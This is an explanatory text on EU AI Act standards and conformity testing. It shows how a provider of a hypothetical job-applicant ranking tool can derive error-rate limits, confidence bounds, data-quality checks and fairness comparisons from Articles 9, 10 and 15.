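Without a harmonised standard, a provider has to show by other means that its system meets the law. Draft standards are a sensible place to start because they show how the committee reads the Act, but they give no presumption of conformity and may change. Narrower international standards can also help. For example, ISO/IEC TS 4213 describes how to measure the performance of machine-learning classifiers. A provider that uses it has a recognised method for calculating error rates but still has to justify those rates.

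Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications", by implementing act. It may do so only if it has already requested a standard and either no standards body accepted the request, the standard is late, the standard doesn't follow the request, or it doesn't sufficiently address fundamental rights. The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a suitable standard, with no such reference expected within a reasonable time.

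Following common specifications gives a provider the same kind of presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. But common specifications are harder to ignore than a voluntary standard, because a provider that doesn't follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

In February 2026 the Commission said that it was not planning common specifications under Article 41, though the delay alone might seem to justify them, and that it might fill the gaps with guidance. It would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that it judged inadequate. Waiting can be defended, because officials would have to find expertise that the committee already has, and a second set of rules could confuse companies that have started to follow the drafts. But guidance doesn't give a presumption of conformity. Without standards or common specifications, providers of certain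 biometric systems also can't choose self-assessment and must use a notified body.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

Many companies hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on managing AI within an organisation. In the EU, the certificate gives no presumption of conformity. The Commission judged the standard unsuitable for satisfying Article 17, citing "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the standard's overall objective.

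ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which a company usually considers in relation to its own objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A company that makes essay-marking software might record the loss of a large customer as a serious risk under the ISO standard, while the Act is concerned with the candidate who loses a university place. The two overlap, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess their systems' effects on individuals and society, and JTC 21's draft matches its clauses to those of the ISO standard. A certified company can therefore reuse much of its paperwork, but it shouldn't present the certificate as proof of compliance with Article 17.

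American law doesn't generally require ISO/IEC 42001 either. Customers may ask for it in contracts, and it could count as a recognised framework for the Texas defence. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, but it lets the developers choose which standards to use.

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, groups a company's work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Testing falls mostly under "measure", which includes tests before deployment and regularly afterwards. The framework sets no pass marks, and NIST doesn't certify companies that use it. Its clearest legal role is in Texas, where the statute names its generative AI companion. The framework has no formal standing in the EU, but a provider may cite work done under it as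 evidence.

NIST has since turned to the details of testing. In 2025 it started a "zero drafts" project, in which its staff write early versions of standards and pass them to private standards bodies to develop. One of the first outlines, from July 2025, was for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation. In January 2026 NIST also published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. It covers how to choose a benchmark that fits the evaluation's purpose, how to run it and how to report the results. These documents are closer than the 2023 framework to what an engineer needs, but they don't require anyone to test, and they don't make a good score legally sufficient.

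### The dispute over who writes the standards

Technical committees can end up deciding questions that aren't purely technical. A standard on bias may favour one measure of fairness over another, and a standard on risk management affects how much risk to people's rights a company may accept. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, objects that private bodies are settling such questions behind closed doors. In July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions.

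Corporate Europe Observatory relied on two judgments of the Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The group argued that the drafting should therefore be open too. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes, have consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests on the committee, which it said a few large companies dominated.

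The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal publishes its reference, and that the judgments therefore don't apply to drafts and minutes. It added that disclosing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also defended industry's role, saying that the work needs technical expertise and that companies are the standards' main users. Seven Commission officials follow the committee as non-voting observers.

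CEN and CENELEC gave the Commission a summary of their transparency practices, which the Commission attached to its reply. In public, they emphasise participation. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) includes a statement that ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work, contributed to EN 18286 from the start. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group for the standard, and the European trade union confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. The public enquiry also gives outsiders a real chance to comment. For instance, the Greek standards body put the full October 2025 draft of EN 18286 on its website.

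There is little evidence on whether the committee's membership is balanced. The Commission cites a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the committee's experts. But an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients, and the complainant wanted to know about such ties. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. Outsiders therefore can't confirm the Commission's figure, and Corporate Europe Observatory can't easily prove its claim.

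The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures, and made several suggestions.

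This outcome clears the Commission, but it doesn't show that the committee is balanced, because the Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC. The complaint about secrecy is still reasonable. The Commission's review can catch a standard that contradicts the Act, but where the Act permits several answers, the committee's choice will usually stand. By the Commission's own reasoning, EN 18286 has been part of EU law since October, so the public has a strong claim to read it. The minutes remain closed, so outsiders can't learn from them who wanted consultation with affected people to be recommended rather than required.

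## Turning a legal requirement into a test with a pass mark

No harmonised standard yet says how accurate a high-risk system must be, so a provider has to derive its own pass mark from the text of the AI Act. For *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues interviewed ten experts and surveyed 15 practitioners. They found that organisations often lacked structured ways to capture the Act's duties and trace them to evidence, though the sample is too small to show how common the problem is.

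A workable procedure has seven steps:

1. Isolate the legal phrase that creates the duty.
2. State the claim about the system that must be true if the provider is to comply.
3. Fix the intended purpose and the conditions of use.
4. Write a requirement that someone can measure.
5. Choose the test or review that will measure it.
6. Set the acceptance limit, or pass mark, before anyone runs the test.
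7. Name the record that will hold the result.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells employers a tool that ranks applicants for interview. The tool scores each application against the job description. Applicants above a cut-off appear on a ranked list for the recruiter. The tool marks everyone else "not recommended", and recruiters seldom open those applications. The company built the tool on a language model licensed from another developer.

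The tool is high-risk under Annex III. It profiles people, so the exemption for low-risk uses is not available.

The company counts a rejection as wrong only when the tool puts a qualified applicant below the cut-off. It doesn't count qualified applicants turned away only for lack of interview places, because an employer with ten places and forty qualified applicants must reject thirty of them, however good the tool is.

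### From Articles 9(8) and 15 to a 5% limit

The EU AI Act's articles often put several duties in one paragraph. To separate them, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, took the smallest numbered unit of the text and split it wherever a new "shall" introduced another duty, which divided Article 9(6) in two. They then discarded permissions, duties that fall on the Commission, and sentences that only introduce a list. This left 87 requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the original Act. They classed 40 as mainly about process, 20 as about documentation and 27 as directly about risks specific to AI, such as unrepresentative data. The four people who sorted them all worked in AI at the same institution and agreed least about the last category, so the 27 is approximate.

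All 18 requirements from Article 9 fell into the process category, so the ranking tool's requirement needs two provisions. Article 15(1) requires the tool to have "an appropriate level of accuracy", and Article 9(8) requires testing against metrics and thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand.

In machine learning, "accuracy" usually means the share of all predictions that are correct. The Act uses the word more broadly. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) cite the Commission's request for standards, which describes accuracy as a system's capability to perform its task and warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy". *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) also interprets the Act as allowing different facets of accuracy in different uses.

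The company must therefore decide which mistakes matter in hiring. Recommending an unqualified applicant wastes some of a recruiter's time, but a qualified applicant who is screened out loses the chance of a job and may never learn why. The company chooses the claim that the tool seldom screens out qualified people, whichever group they belong to.

**The purpose and conditions.** The company limits the tool to administrative jobs in Ireland and applications written in English, and it doesn't let employers change the cut-off. Each limit makes the test easier to design. The company's advertising must respect the same limits, because it helps define the tool's intended purpose.

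**The measurable requirement.** The company writes: *of applicants whom independent experts judge qualified, the tool wrongly rejects at most 5%, overall and in each relevant group.*

Ordinary statistical accuracy would be a poor substitute because it counts wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances equally. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 200 of them are qualified, and the tool sorts 970 correctly, for an accuracy of 97%. If all 30 mistakes are qualified people below the cut-off, the tool has wrongly rejected 15% of the qualified applicants. If all 30 are unqualified people above it, the tool has wrongly rejected nobody. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues make the same point about an app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8% in detecting skin cancer. Melanoma is so rare that software that never detected it could score about as well.

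An overall figure can also hide a failure in one group. Say 20 of the 200 qualified applicants are over 55, and the tool wrongly rejects five of them and five of the other 180:

- applicants over 55: 5 ÷ 20 = 25%
- everyone else: 5 ÷ 180 ≈ 2.8%
- overall: 10 ÷ 200 = 5%

The tool passes overall but fails badly for older applicants, though 20 people are too few for a firm conclusion. Most of the relevant groups are defined by characteristics in discrimination law, including sex, age, ethnic origin and disability. The company may add other groups that its tool could plausibly disadvantage, such as people returning from a career break.

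The word "qualified" is harder to define than the percentage. If the company defines it by employers' past decisions, the tool can pass by copying those decisions, including their prejudices. Independent experts' judgements are better if the experts know the job, apply written criteria and don't see the tool's scores. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, suggest useful questions about such experts, including how the provider selected them, whether they work for it, and whether they bring a variety of perspectives. Even good experts judge only the application, not how the applicant performs over a year of work. Meeting the requirement shows that the tool agrees with the experts. To validate the tool, the company must also explain why their judgement is a fair stand-in for ability to do the job.

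The company needs a second requirement, such as a minimum share of qualified people among those the tool recommends. A tool that recommended everybody would never wrongly reject anyone, but it would be useless to employers.

To test the tool, the company collects past applications of the kind it will handle, asks the experts to judge them, runs the finished version of the tool on the same applications and counts how many the tool wrongly rejects. A review of the design documents could not supply that figure. For other duties, a review is the right choice, such as reading the instructions for use to check that they state the tool's accuracy.

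**The acceptance limit.** The Act does not contain the figure of 5%. One way to reach a number is the formula that Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, propose for robustness tests:

minimum pass rate = the higher of (floor) and (baseline − permitted drop)

The baseline is the performance the provider claims in its technical documentation. The permitted drop is the largest decline from that baseline the provider will accept, and the floor comes from a published benchmark or standard. The minimum is the baseline minus the permitted drop, or the floor if that is higher. If the provider claims that its tool recommends 97% of qualified applicants, allows a drop of one percentage point and uses a floor of 95%, the minimum is 96%, so the tool may wrongly reject up to 4% of them. If the provider claims only 90%, the floor applies and the tool may wrongly reject up to 5%.

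Paul and Nandy require the provider to record all three inputs with their sources so that an assessor can challenge each one, which is better than having only a number in a test script. But the baseline is the provider's own claim, so only the floor prevents an unambitious provider from setting the pass mark too low. Without an accepted floor for hiring tools, the formula mostly replaces the problem of choosing a pass mark with the problem of choosing a floor.

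A comparison with people is more informative. If recruiters screening the same applications without the tool wrongly reject 8% of qualified applicants, a limit of 5% would improve on current practice, but it would fall short of the state of the art if several competing products achieved 3%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that someone must also decide whether to compare the system with an average human or the best one, and that a system that replaces an expert may need to perform better than one that only assists.

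The company can usually reduce the rate of wrong rejections by lowering the cut-off, but recruiters then have to read more unsuitable applications. The company can measure how many more, but it can't use data to determine how many wasted readings one qualified person's chance of an interview is worth. If 100,000 qualified people a year apply through the tool, a 5% limit on wrong rejections allows up to 5,000 of them a year.

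The company records the result in a dated and signed test report in the technical file, along with the version of the tool, the limit and why it chose that limit. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the Act's documentation rules require providers to justify their metrics and to report accuracy for relevant groups as well as overall. The company must also put the figures in the instructions for use, where employers will see them.

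The table sets out the finished requirement and what settles each part of it.

| Part | Entry for the ranking tool | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal phrases | "An appropriate level of accuracy" (Article 15(1)); "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" (Article 9(8)) | Law |
| Claim | The tool seldom screens out qualified people, whichever group they belong to | Value judgement about which errors matter, guided by law |
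| Purpose and conditions | Administrative jobs in Ireland; applications in English; fixed cut-off | The company's choice, which then binds it in law |
| Measure | Share of expert-judged qualified applicants below the cut-off, overall and by group | Engineering; law supplies most of the groups |
| Test | Finished version, run on past applications that experts have judged without seeing its scores | Engineering |
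| Acceptance limit | At most 5%, approved before the test | Value judgement, within what the law will accept |
| Record | Signed test report in the technical file; figures in the instructions for use | Law |

### Who should approve the 5%

The Act does not specify who should approve the limit. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, cites British guidance that lists approval by senior staff or an ethics board as a possibility for high-risk AI. The guidance's example of a threshold is that reviewers should find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. The ranking tool's provider should not adopt that number, because it does not account for which outputs are unacceptable or whom they harm.

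Engineers shouldn't approve the 5% alone. They know what the tool can achieve and what meeting a stricter limit would take, and they should put both in writing. But deciding how many qualified people a company may turn away by mistake takes more than engineering knowledge, and a team with a launch date has an interest in a limit it can meet. A named senior manager who can delay the launch and will have to answer for the harm is a better approver. That manager should first hear from a lawyer, from recruiters, and from people who can speak for applicants, such as a trade union or a disability organisation. The draft of EN 18286 calls such consultation essential for recruitment systems, though only in an example.

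Internal approval doesn't bind a market surveillance authority, so the manager should also record why the company rejected a stricter limit, such as 3%, and who disagreed.

### The mapping by Buscemi and colleagues

A provider needs dozens of requirements like this one, and researchers have published several lists to start from. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) contains one of the most detailed, which sorts the Act's duties into eleven groups. Seven follow the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019: human oversight, robustness, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. The other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping.

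They divide the groups into 48 smaller requirements and attach 66 activities. Each activity is either a control, meaning a safeguard in how people build or run the system, or a test of how the system behaves. Each applies to one or more of the data, the model, the organisation's processes and the final product. For example, checking whether a model's confidence scores match its performance is a test of the model, while keeping a chart of who is responsible for what is a control on processes.

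This classification shows where a provider has paperwork but no measurements. The mapping itself has 53 controls and only 13 tests under this classification. Some of the tests are weaker than the label suggests. For example, the stress-testing activity is to assess whether the system "has been exposed to extreme loads or edge cases", so an assessor could tick it off even if the system failed the stress test.

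Buscemi and colleagues applied the mapping to software under development at Scania, a Swedish vehicle manufacturer, that monitors messages between a vehicle's electronic components and flags possible cyberattacks. They class the software as high-risk, although the Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to sector law. Some entries report that the team ran early models under heavy simulated traffic and attacked the system with manipulated messages. Others describe plans, such as a screen notice in future vehicles to show when the AI is active. The validation entry lists detection rate, speed under heavy traffic and robustness to noise, but gives no result or pass mark for any of them.

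The case shows how to fill in the mapping, but not whether the mapping improves compliance. Testing that would have required a comparison, such as a similar team working without the mapping, and an independent assessor to judge both teams' files.

One of the mapping's two larger gaps is in human oversight. All seven activities under that heading are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over and that the system keeps logs. None tests whether operators notice and correct mistakes. The ranking tool could satisfy the relevant rows with an "override" button even if no recruiter ever pressed it. Article 14 concerns whether people can oversee the system effectively, which depends at least partly on the people themselves.

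The other gap is that the activities the mapping lists under Article 10 don't cover representativeness, although the article requires testing data to be relevant and sufficiently representative. Most of the nine activities come from data protection, such as limiting the purpose of collection, encryption, access rights and consent. Two others track where data came from and how they changed. The mapping covers representativeness in two activities under fairness, so a company that worked through only the Article 10 rows could believe its testing data met the requirement because they were encrypted and collected with proper consent, even if every application came from a man under 40.

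For the ranking tool, the closest activities are checking that the provider applies fairness metrics across protected groups and that it has compiled performance evidence. These help the company find the right test, but not decide whether the pass mark should be 5% or 10%.

### Contracts, questionnaires and generated requirements

*The European Artificial Intelligence Act* (Heidemann, Herd and colleagues, 2024), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, matches Articles 9 to 15 to quality attributes such as fairness, traceability and robustness. Its framework builds on a list of such attributes for AI proposed in *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Kelly, Zafar and colleagues, 2024). Each company in the supply chain then gets a "design contract" that states what it guarantees about its own component and what it assumes about the other companies' components.

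One example is a robot that inspects parts and must stop when a person comes near. The developer of the person-detection software assumes, among other things, that the training data represent the population in which the robot will work. If those assumptions hold, the developer guarantees that the software's output is not biased towards any protected attribute. An argument diagram links each guarantee to evidence.

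This shows dependencies that the mapping by Buscemi and colleagues leaves implicit. The ranking tool's 5% also depends on assumptions: employers use the tool only for administrative jobs, applications are in English, and the supplier of the language model doesn't replace the model without notice. If one fails, the test result no longer supports the claim, and a contract shows whose job it was to keep the assumption true. But the guarantee in the robot example has no number. "Not biased" could mean no measurable difference between groups, or it could allow a difference of three percentage points, so two honest engineers could disagree about whether the software meets the guarantee.

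Punzi and colleagues worked with staff at a bank to write a questionnaire for recruitment tools built on another company's language model. The questionnaire breaks Articles 9 to 15 and the Act's documentation annex into 94 checklist items and 488 questions, which fit the ranking tool much more closely than the general mappings do. One question asks which features of a candidate the provider assumes will predict job performance, and the suggested evidence includes removing items from a CV to see how the score changes. They also point out that a provider that licenses a closed model may be unable to obtain some of the evidence but is still responsible for compliance, which better requirements can't fix. The questionnaire has yet to be evaluated empirically, and a team could answer all 488 questions without committing to a pass mark.

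AI can now draft the requirements too. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, tested a program that reads a system's documentation and writes requirements, each with a reference to the amended Act. It produced 126 requirements for an open-source tool that ranks CVs. Five AI ethics experts rated a sample of 37 requirements for this tool and a medical one, and the majority judged each one correct and complete against the text it cited. The experts were not lawyers, and they did not check whether the program had missed a duty. Some also remarked that subjective wording made it unclear how to verify that a system met the requirement. The program can save a provider much of the work of drafting requirements, but people still have to decide what to measure and how much error to accept.

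### How the translation goes wrong

A provider can choose a metric that misses the harm the law is about. Suppose the company had measured how often the tool agreed with recruiters' past decisions and had found 96% agreement. If those recruiters routinely passed over people with career breaks, the tool has learned to do the same, and a higher score would mean that it copies their discrimination more closely. To check a metric, a provider can imagine the worst outcome that the legal provision should prevent and ask whether the metric would get worse if it happened.

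Setting the limit after seeing the result plainly breaches Article 9(8), but it is easier to undermine the limit without noticing. Suppose the limit is 5% and the tool wrongly rejects 6.3% of qualified applicants. Someone suggests leaving out the applications on which the experts disagreed, or the engineers adjust the cut-off and rerun the test on the same applications until the figure drops below 5%. The written limit is unchanged, but a pass no longer shows that the tool meets it. The company should decide before the test how to treat disputed applications, and should use fresh applications after changing the tool. If it has a good reason to revise the limit, the manager who approved the old one should sign the new one and explain it before the next test.

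The third common failure is to check documents instead of testing the system. Paul and Nandy examined a financial advice chatbot whose operators rebuilt its library of reference documents every week. Three rebuilds over six weeks raised its rate of false answers from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions. The chatbot's fact sheet didn't change, so checking only that it existed and was complete would have revealed nothing wrong. The ranking tool's file could likewise contain a fairness policy, a list of protected groups and a signed statement that the company had tested for bias, without showing how many qualified applicants the tool rejected in each group. An assessor should ask for those figures.

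## Testing accuracy, data quality and performance across groups

Suppose the company that makes the ranking tool, the hypothetical product that sorts job applicants for interview, runs its final test. Experts have read 2,000 past applications and judged 400 of the applicants qualified. The tool sorts the same applications as follows.

| | Tool recommends | Tool rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
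| Qualified | 388 | 12 | 400 |
| Not qualified | 240 | 1,360 | 1,600 |

The tool is right about 1,748 of the 2,000 applicants, which a machine-learning engineer would report as 87.4% accuracy. Article 15 of the AI Act uses "accuracy" more broadly, to mean how well a system performs its task, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) treats the engineer's figure as one of several possible metrics. In 2022, ICCL, an Irish civil liberties group, objected that the proposed Act wrongly relied on accuracy metrics.

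No standard yet specifies which metric the company should use. JTC 21, the European committee that drafts the standards, once planned to cover accuracy together with robustness in prEN 18229-2, but accuracy now has its own draft, prEN 18229-4. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page of DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the project's start date.

### Which errors to count

The tool rejected 12 of 400 qualified applicants, a false negative rate of 3%, and approved 240 of 1,600 unqualified applicants, a false positive rate of 15%. The company's 5% limit applies to false negatives, the more harmful error in hiring.

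In other uses, false positives do more harm than false negatives. AESIA (2025), in a non-binding guide to accuracy, gives the example of software that looks for false complaints. If "positive" means a complaint flagged as false, a false positive may lead the authorities not to take a genuine complainant seriously.

For that software, AESIA's example uses the area under the ROC curve. This is the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen false report a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Developers can use it to compare designs, but it doesn't measure how many genuine complainants the software flags at the cut-off in use. The example sensibly adds a table of each type of error.

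The guide's other example, a system for promoting employees, uses discounted cumulative gain, which gives a higher score when the most relevant candidates are near the top of the list. This metric would be a poor main metric for the ranking tool because the score hardly changes when a qualified applicant slips from 600th place to just below the cut-off, even though that applicant loses the chance of an interview.

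Combined scores can also hide the harm. The tool's F1 score of about 0.75 combines recall, the share of qualified applicants it recommends (97%), with precision, the share of recommended applicants who are qualified (388 ÷ 628, or 62%). A tool with 62% recall and 97% precision would have the same score but would reject 38% of qualified applicants. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting such metrics separately for this reason, though they note that the provider must then set a threshold for each.

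Calibration matters when people act on the score itself. A system is well calibrated if, among the cases it scores at 80%, about 80% turn out to be positive. Suppose the ranking tool displays "75% likely to be qualified" beside 200 applicants, and the experts judge only 90 of them (45%) qualified. The display misleads recruiters, even if applicants with higher scores are more often qualified. The company could correct the scores or stop displaying them as probabilities.

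### What a probabilistic threshold needs

Article 9(8) requires "probabilistic thresholds", but "at most 5%" is not yet a complete one. The company wants to know the error rate among all future applicants and can observe it only in a sample. Before the test, it therefore also has to fix the population, the sample size, the confidence level and the rule for passing. A complete version might read: *from a random sample of 400 qualified applicants for administrative jobs in Ireland, the test must show with 95% confidence that the tool wrongly rejects no more than 5%.*

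The Act doesn't require 95% confidence, or any other level, so a provider could argue that an observed error rate of 5% or less is enough. But small tests are then easy to pass by luck. A tool that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants has a 39% chance of making at most one error in a sample of 20, which would appear to meet the 5% limit.

The calculation is simplest when the test finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5% when p is at the limit:

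n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

- for a limit of 5%, at least 59 cases
- for a limit of 1%, at least 299 cases
- for a limit of 0.1%, at least 2,995 cases

If a test finds no errors, the number of cases needed is roughly 3 divided by the error-rate limit, so showing a very low error rate takes many cases. Each error raises the number needed. With a 5% limit, a test with one error needs 93 cases and a test with two needs 124.

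These figures assume that the cases are independent and represent the people on whom employers will use the tool. Suppose the 400 qualified applicants came from ten vacancies, 40 from each, and the tool's errors within each vacancy are slightly correlated, at 0.05. A standard survey formula divides the sample by 1 + (40 − 1) × 0.05, which leaves the equivalent of about 136 independent cases. A 3% error rate in 136 cases would not pass. Unrepresentative cases are a worse problem because collecting more of them doesn't help. For example, testers would learn little about how the tool treats people over 55 from a thousand applications by recent graduates.

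### Twelve errors in 400 and two in 40

When a test finds errors, the company can calculate an exact upper bound. For x errors in n cases, this is the value of p that solves:

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed from k = 0 to x

The left-hand side is the chance of seeing x or fewer errors. If the true error rate were above the bound, x or fewer errors would occur less than 5% of the time. The tool passes if the bound is no higher than the limit.

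| Qualified applicants | Errors | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Meets the 5% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 of 400 | 3% | 4.8% | Yes |
| Over 55 | 2 of 40 | 5% | 14.9% | Not shown |

The tool only just passes overall, since a thirteenth error would have pushed the upper bound above 5%. For applicants over 55, the true error rate could be anywhere from 1% to nearly three times the limit. The test included only 40 people in this group, too few to tell whether the tool treats older applicants badly.

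The company could have known this beforehand. Even with no errors, 40 cases give an upper bound of 7.2%, so the group could not have passed. Checking the planned sample size for each group takes a few minutes and can avoid a wasted test.

A good tool can also fail by chance. If the ranking tool's true error rate is 3%, it has only about a 58% chance of passing a test on 400 qualified applicants, but about a 94% chance with 1,000. Requiring the tool to pass for every group makes failure more likely. If it has a 90% chance of passing for each of eight groups and the results are independent, it passes for all eight only 43% of the time. A company that repeats the test until the tool passes undermines the result. A tool whose true error rate is exactly at the limit may have up to a 5% chance of passing each test, and so up to a 23% chance of passing at least one of five, even if each test uses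 new applications.

Two common statistical methods are less suitable here. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the test data, as the most common way to estimate uncertainty in machine learning. But if a test found no errors, every new sample also contains none, so the estimated uncertainty is zero. AESIA recommends significance tests such as Wilcoxon's, which are good for comparing two versions of a model, but finding that one version is better doesn't show that either meets the limit.

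### When a group is too small

The best remedy is more data. The experts would have to read about 20,000 applications, taken as they come, to find 400 qualified applicants over 55. The company can instead collect extra applications from over-55s, and it needs about 1,800 more if a fifth of these applicants are qualified. It must then weight the overall rate so that older applicants count only in proportion to their share of real applicants. Article 10(3), in the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, lets a provider meet the data requirements through a combination of datasets.

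Pooling means combining groups that the company has good reason to think the tool treats alike, such as over-55s applying for payroll jobs and over-55s applying for reception jobs. The company should decide which groups to pool before it sees the results. If it combined older applicants with disabled applicants merely to reach 59 cases, a low error rate in one group could hide a high rate in the other.

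Narrowing the intended purpose works for some gaps. A company with few applications for legal secretaries can exclude that job. It can't sensibly exclude people over 55, since an employer that refused to consider them would very likely break age discrimination law. The company could instead redesign the product so that recruiters read every application, but it would then need evidence that they do.

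In the instructions for use, the company should report that the tool failed to recommend two of 40 qualified older applicants, and that the upper bound on this error rate is 15%. Reporting only that it recommended 95% of them would make weak evidence look strong. This disclosure is necessary, but telling employers that the tool's accuracy for older applicants is unknown doesn't make that accuracy appropriate under Article 15.

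Some groups, such as people with a rare disability, will always be too small to test against a 5% limit. For these groups, the company can use paired tests, in which it changes one detail of an application, such as a mention of a wheelchair, and checks whether the score moves. These tests need few real applicants, but they can miss subtler effects, such as that of an unusual career path caused by years of illness. The company should therefore present the results as supporting evidence, not as proof that the group meets the limit.

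### Checking whether the data are good enough

A provider can check most of what Article 10 demands of testing data by comparing the data with the intended use.

**Target population.** The company should list the features that could affect the tool's performance, such as job, region, age, career breaks and CV format, and compare their shares in the test data with those among real applicants. It also needs to check combinations of features, because a dataset can be half women and one-fifth over-55s and still contain almost no women over 55. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that balancing several features at once takes either a very large dataset or compromises that can leave such combinations poorly measured. Collecting equal numbers from each group is a different aim from matching the real population. In AESIA's example, the developers collect complaints in equal proportion from each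 territory. That helps them compare territories, but an unweighted average would give a small province as much influence as Madrid.

**Label quality.** Errors in the experts' judgements can make the tool look much less accurate than it is. Suppose the experts wrongly label 80 of the 1,600 unqualified applicants as qualified, and the tool correctly rejects 68 of them. The company would add those 68 to the 12 real wrongful rejections and count 80 among 480 "qualified" applicants, a rate of 16.7%, when the true rate is 3%. Experts' errors can also hide the tool's errors. If the experts and the tool both undervalue people with career breaks, the experts label those people unqualified and their rejections never count as errors. The company should have at least two experts judge each application independently, record how often they disagree, and check whether they disagree more about some groups.

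Test results overstate accuracy if the tool has already learned from the test cases, a problem called **leakage**. AESIA's developers calculate a digital fingerprint from each complaint's text and use it to keep the training and test sets separate. This catches exact copies, but a CV with one line changed gets a new fingerprint. It is safer to put all of a person's applications in the same set. JTC 21 appears to be considering a similar approach. Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* lists "semantic independence of testing data" among the topics of the June 2025 draft of the data standard.

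Article 10(2) requires providers to identify data gaps or shortcomings that prevent compliance, and how to address them. Some gaps are not visible in the data. For example, if an applicant could not complete the online form with a screen reader, the data contains no application from that person. The company has to look for such people in other ways, such as asking disability organisations and checking where applicants abandon the form.

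The draft data standard, prEN 18284, will define measures of representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*. It was still in development in July 2026, when Luxembourg's Portail Qualité published its data sheet *AI Act and Standardization*.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

Some of the data the company needs to compare groups, such as age and sex, are ordinary personal data under EU law. Ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation are among the "special categories", which organisations generally may not process without a specific legal ground. Article 4a of the AI Act provides one for detecting and correcting bias. It has applied since July 2026 so that, according to the Omnibus recitals, providers can prepare before the high-risk duties begin.

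The provider may use such data only as far as strictly necessary, and must meet all of these conditions as well as ordinary data protection law:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively;
- technical limits prevent reuse, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes;
- only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the provider documents that access;
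- no other party receives or can access the data;
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- its records explain why it needed the data and why other data were not enough.

The Omnibus also extended this permission to deployers and to providers of systems that aren't high-risk, but doesn't require them to look for bias. An employer using the ranking tool could therefore check its own applicants' results by ethnic origin under the same conditions.

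Some of the conditions are hard to apply. Davenport, who convenes the group writing the data standard, wonders how to standardise "strictly necessary" and "cannot be effectively fulfilled". It is unclear whether the ban on access by other parties prevents the company from giving the data to an outside testing laboratory. The duty to delete the data also conflicts with letting an authority rerun the test later. The company can keep the code, the group totals and the error counts, but nobody will be able to check an individual's classification.

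Article 4a doesn't require applicants to reveal anything. If only a third of them state their ethnic origin, the company should report how many did and consider whether those who declined might have fared differently.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and the experts judge 50 qualified in group A and 20 in group B. The tool recommends 90% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones in both groups.

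| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and recommended | 45 (90%) | 18 (90%) |
| Unqualified and recommended | 5 (10%) | 8 (10%) |
| All recommended | 50 | 26 |
| Share of those recommended who are qualified | 90% | 69% |

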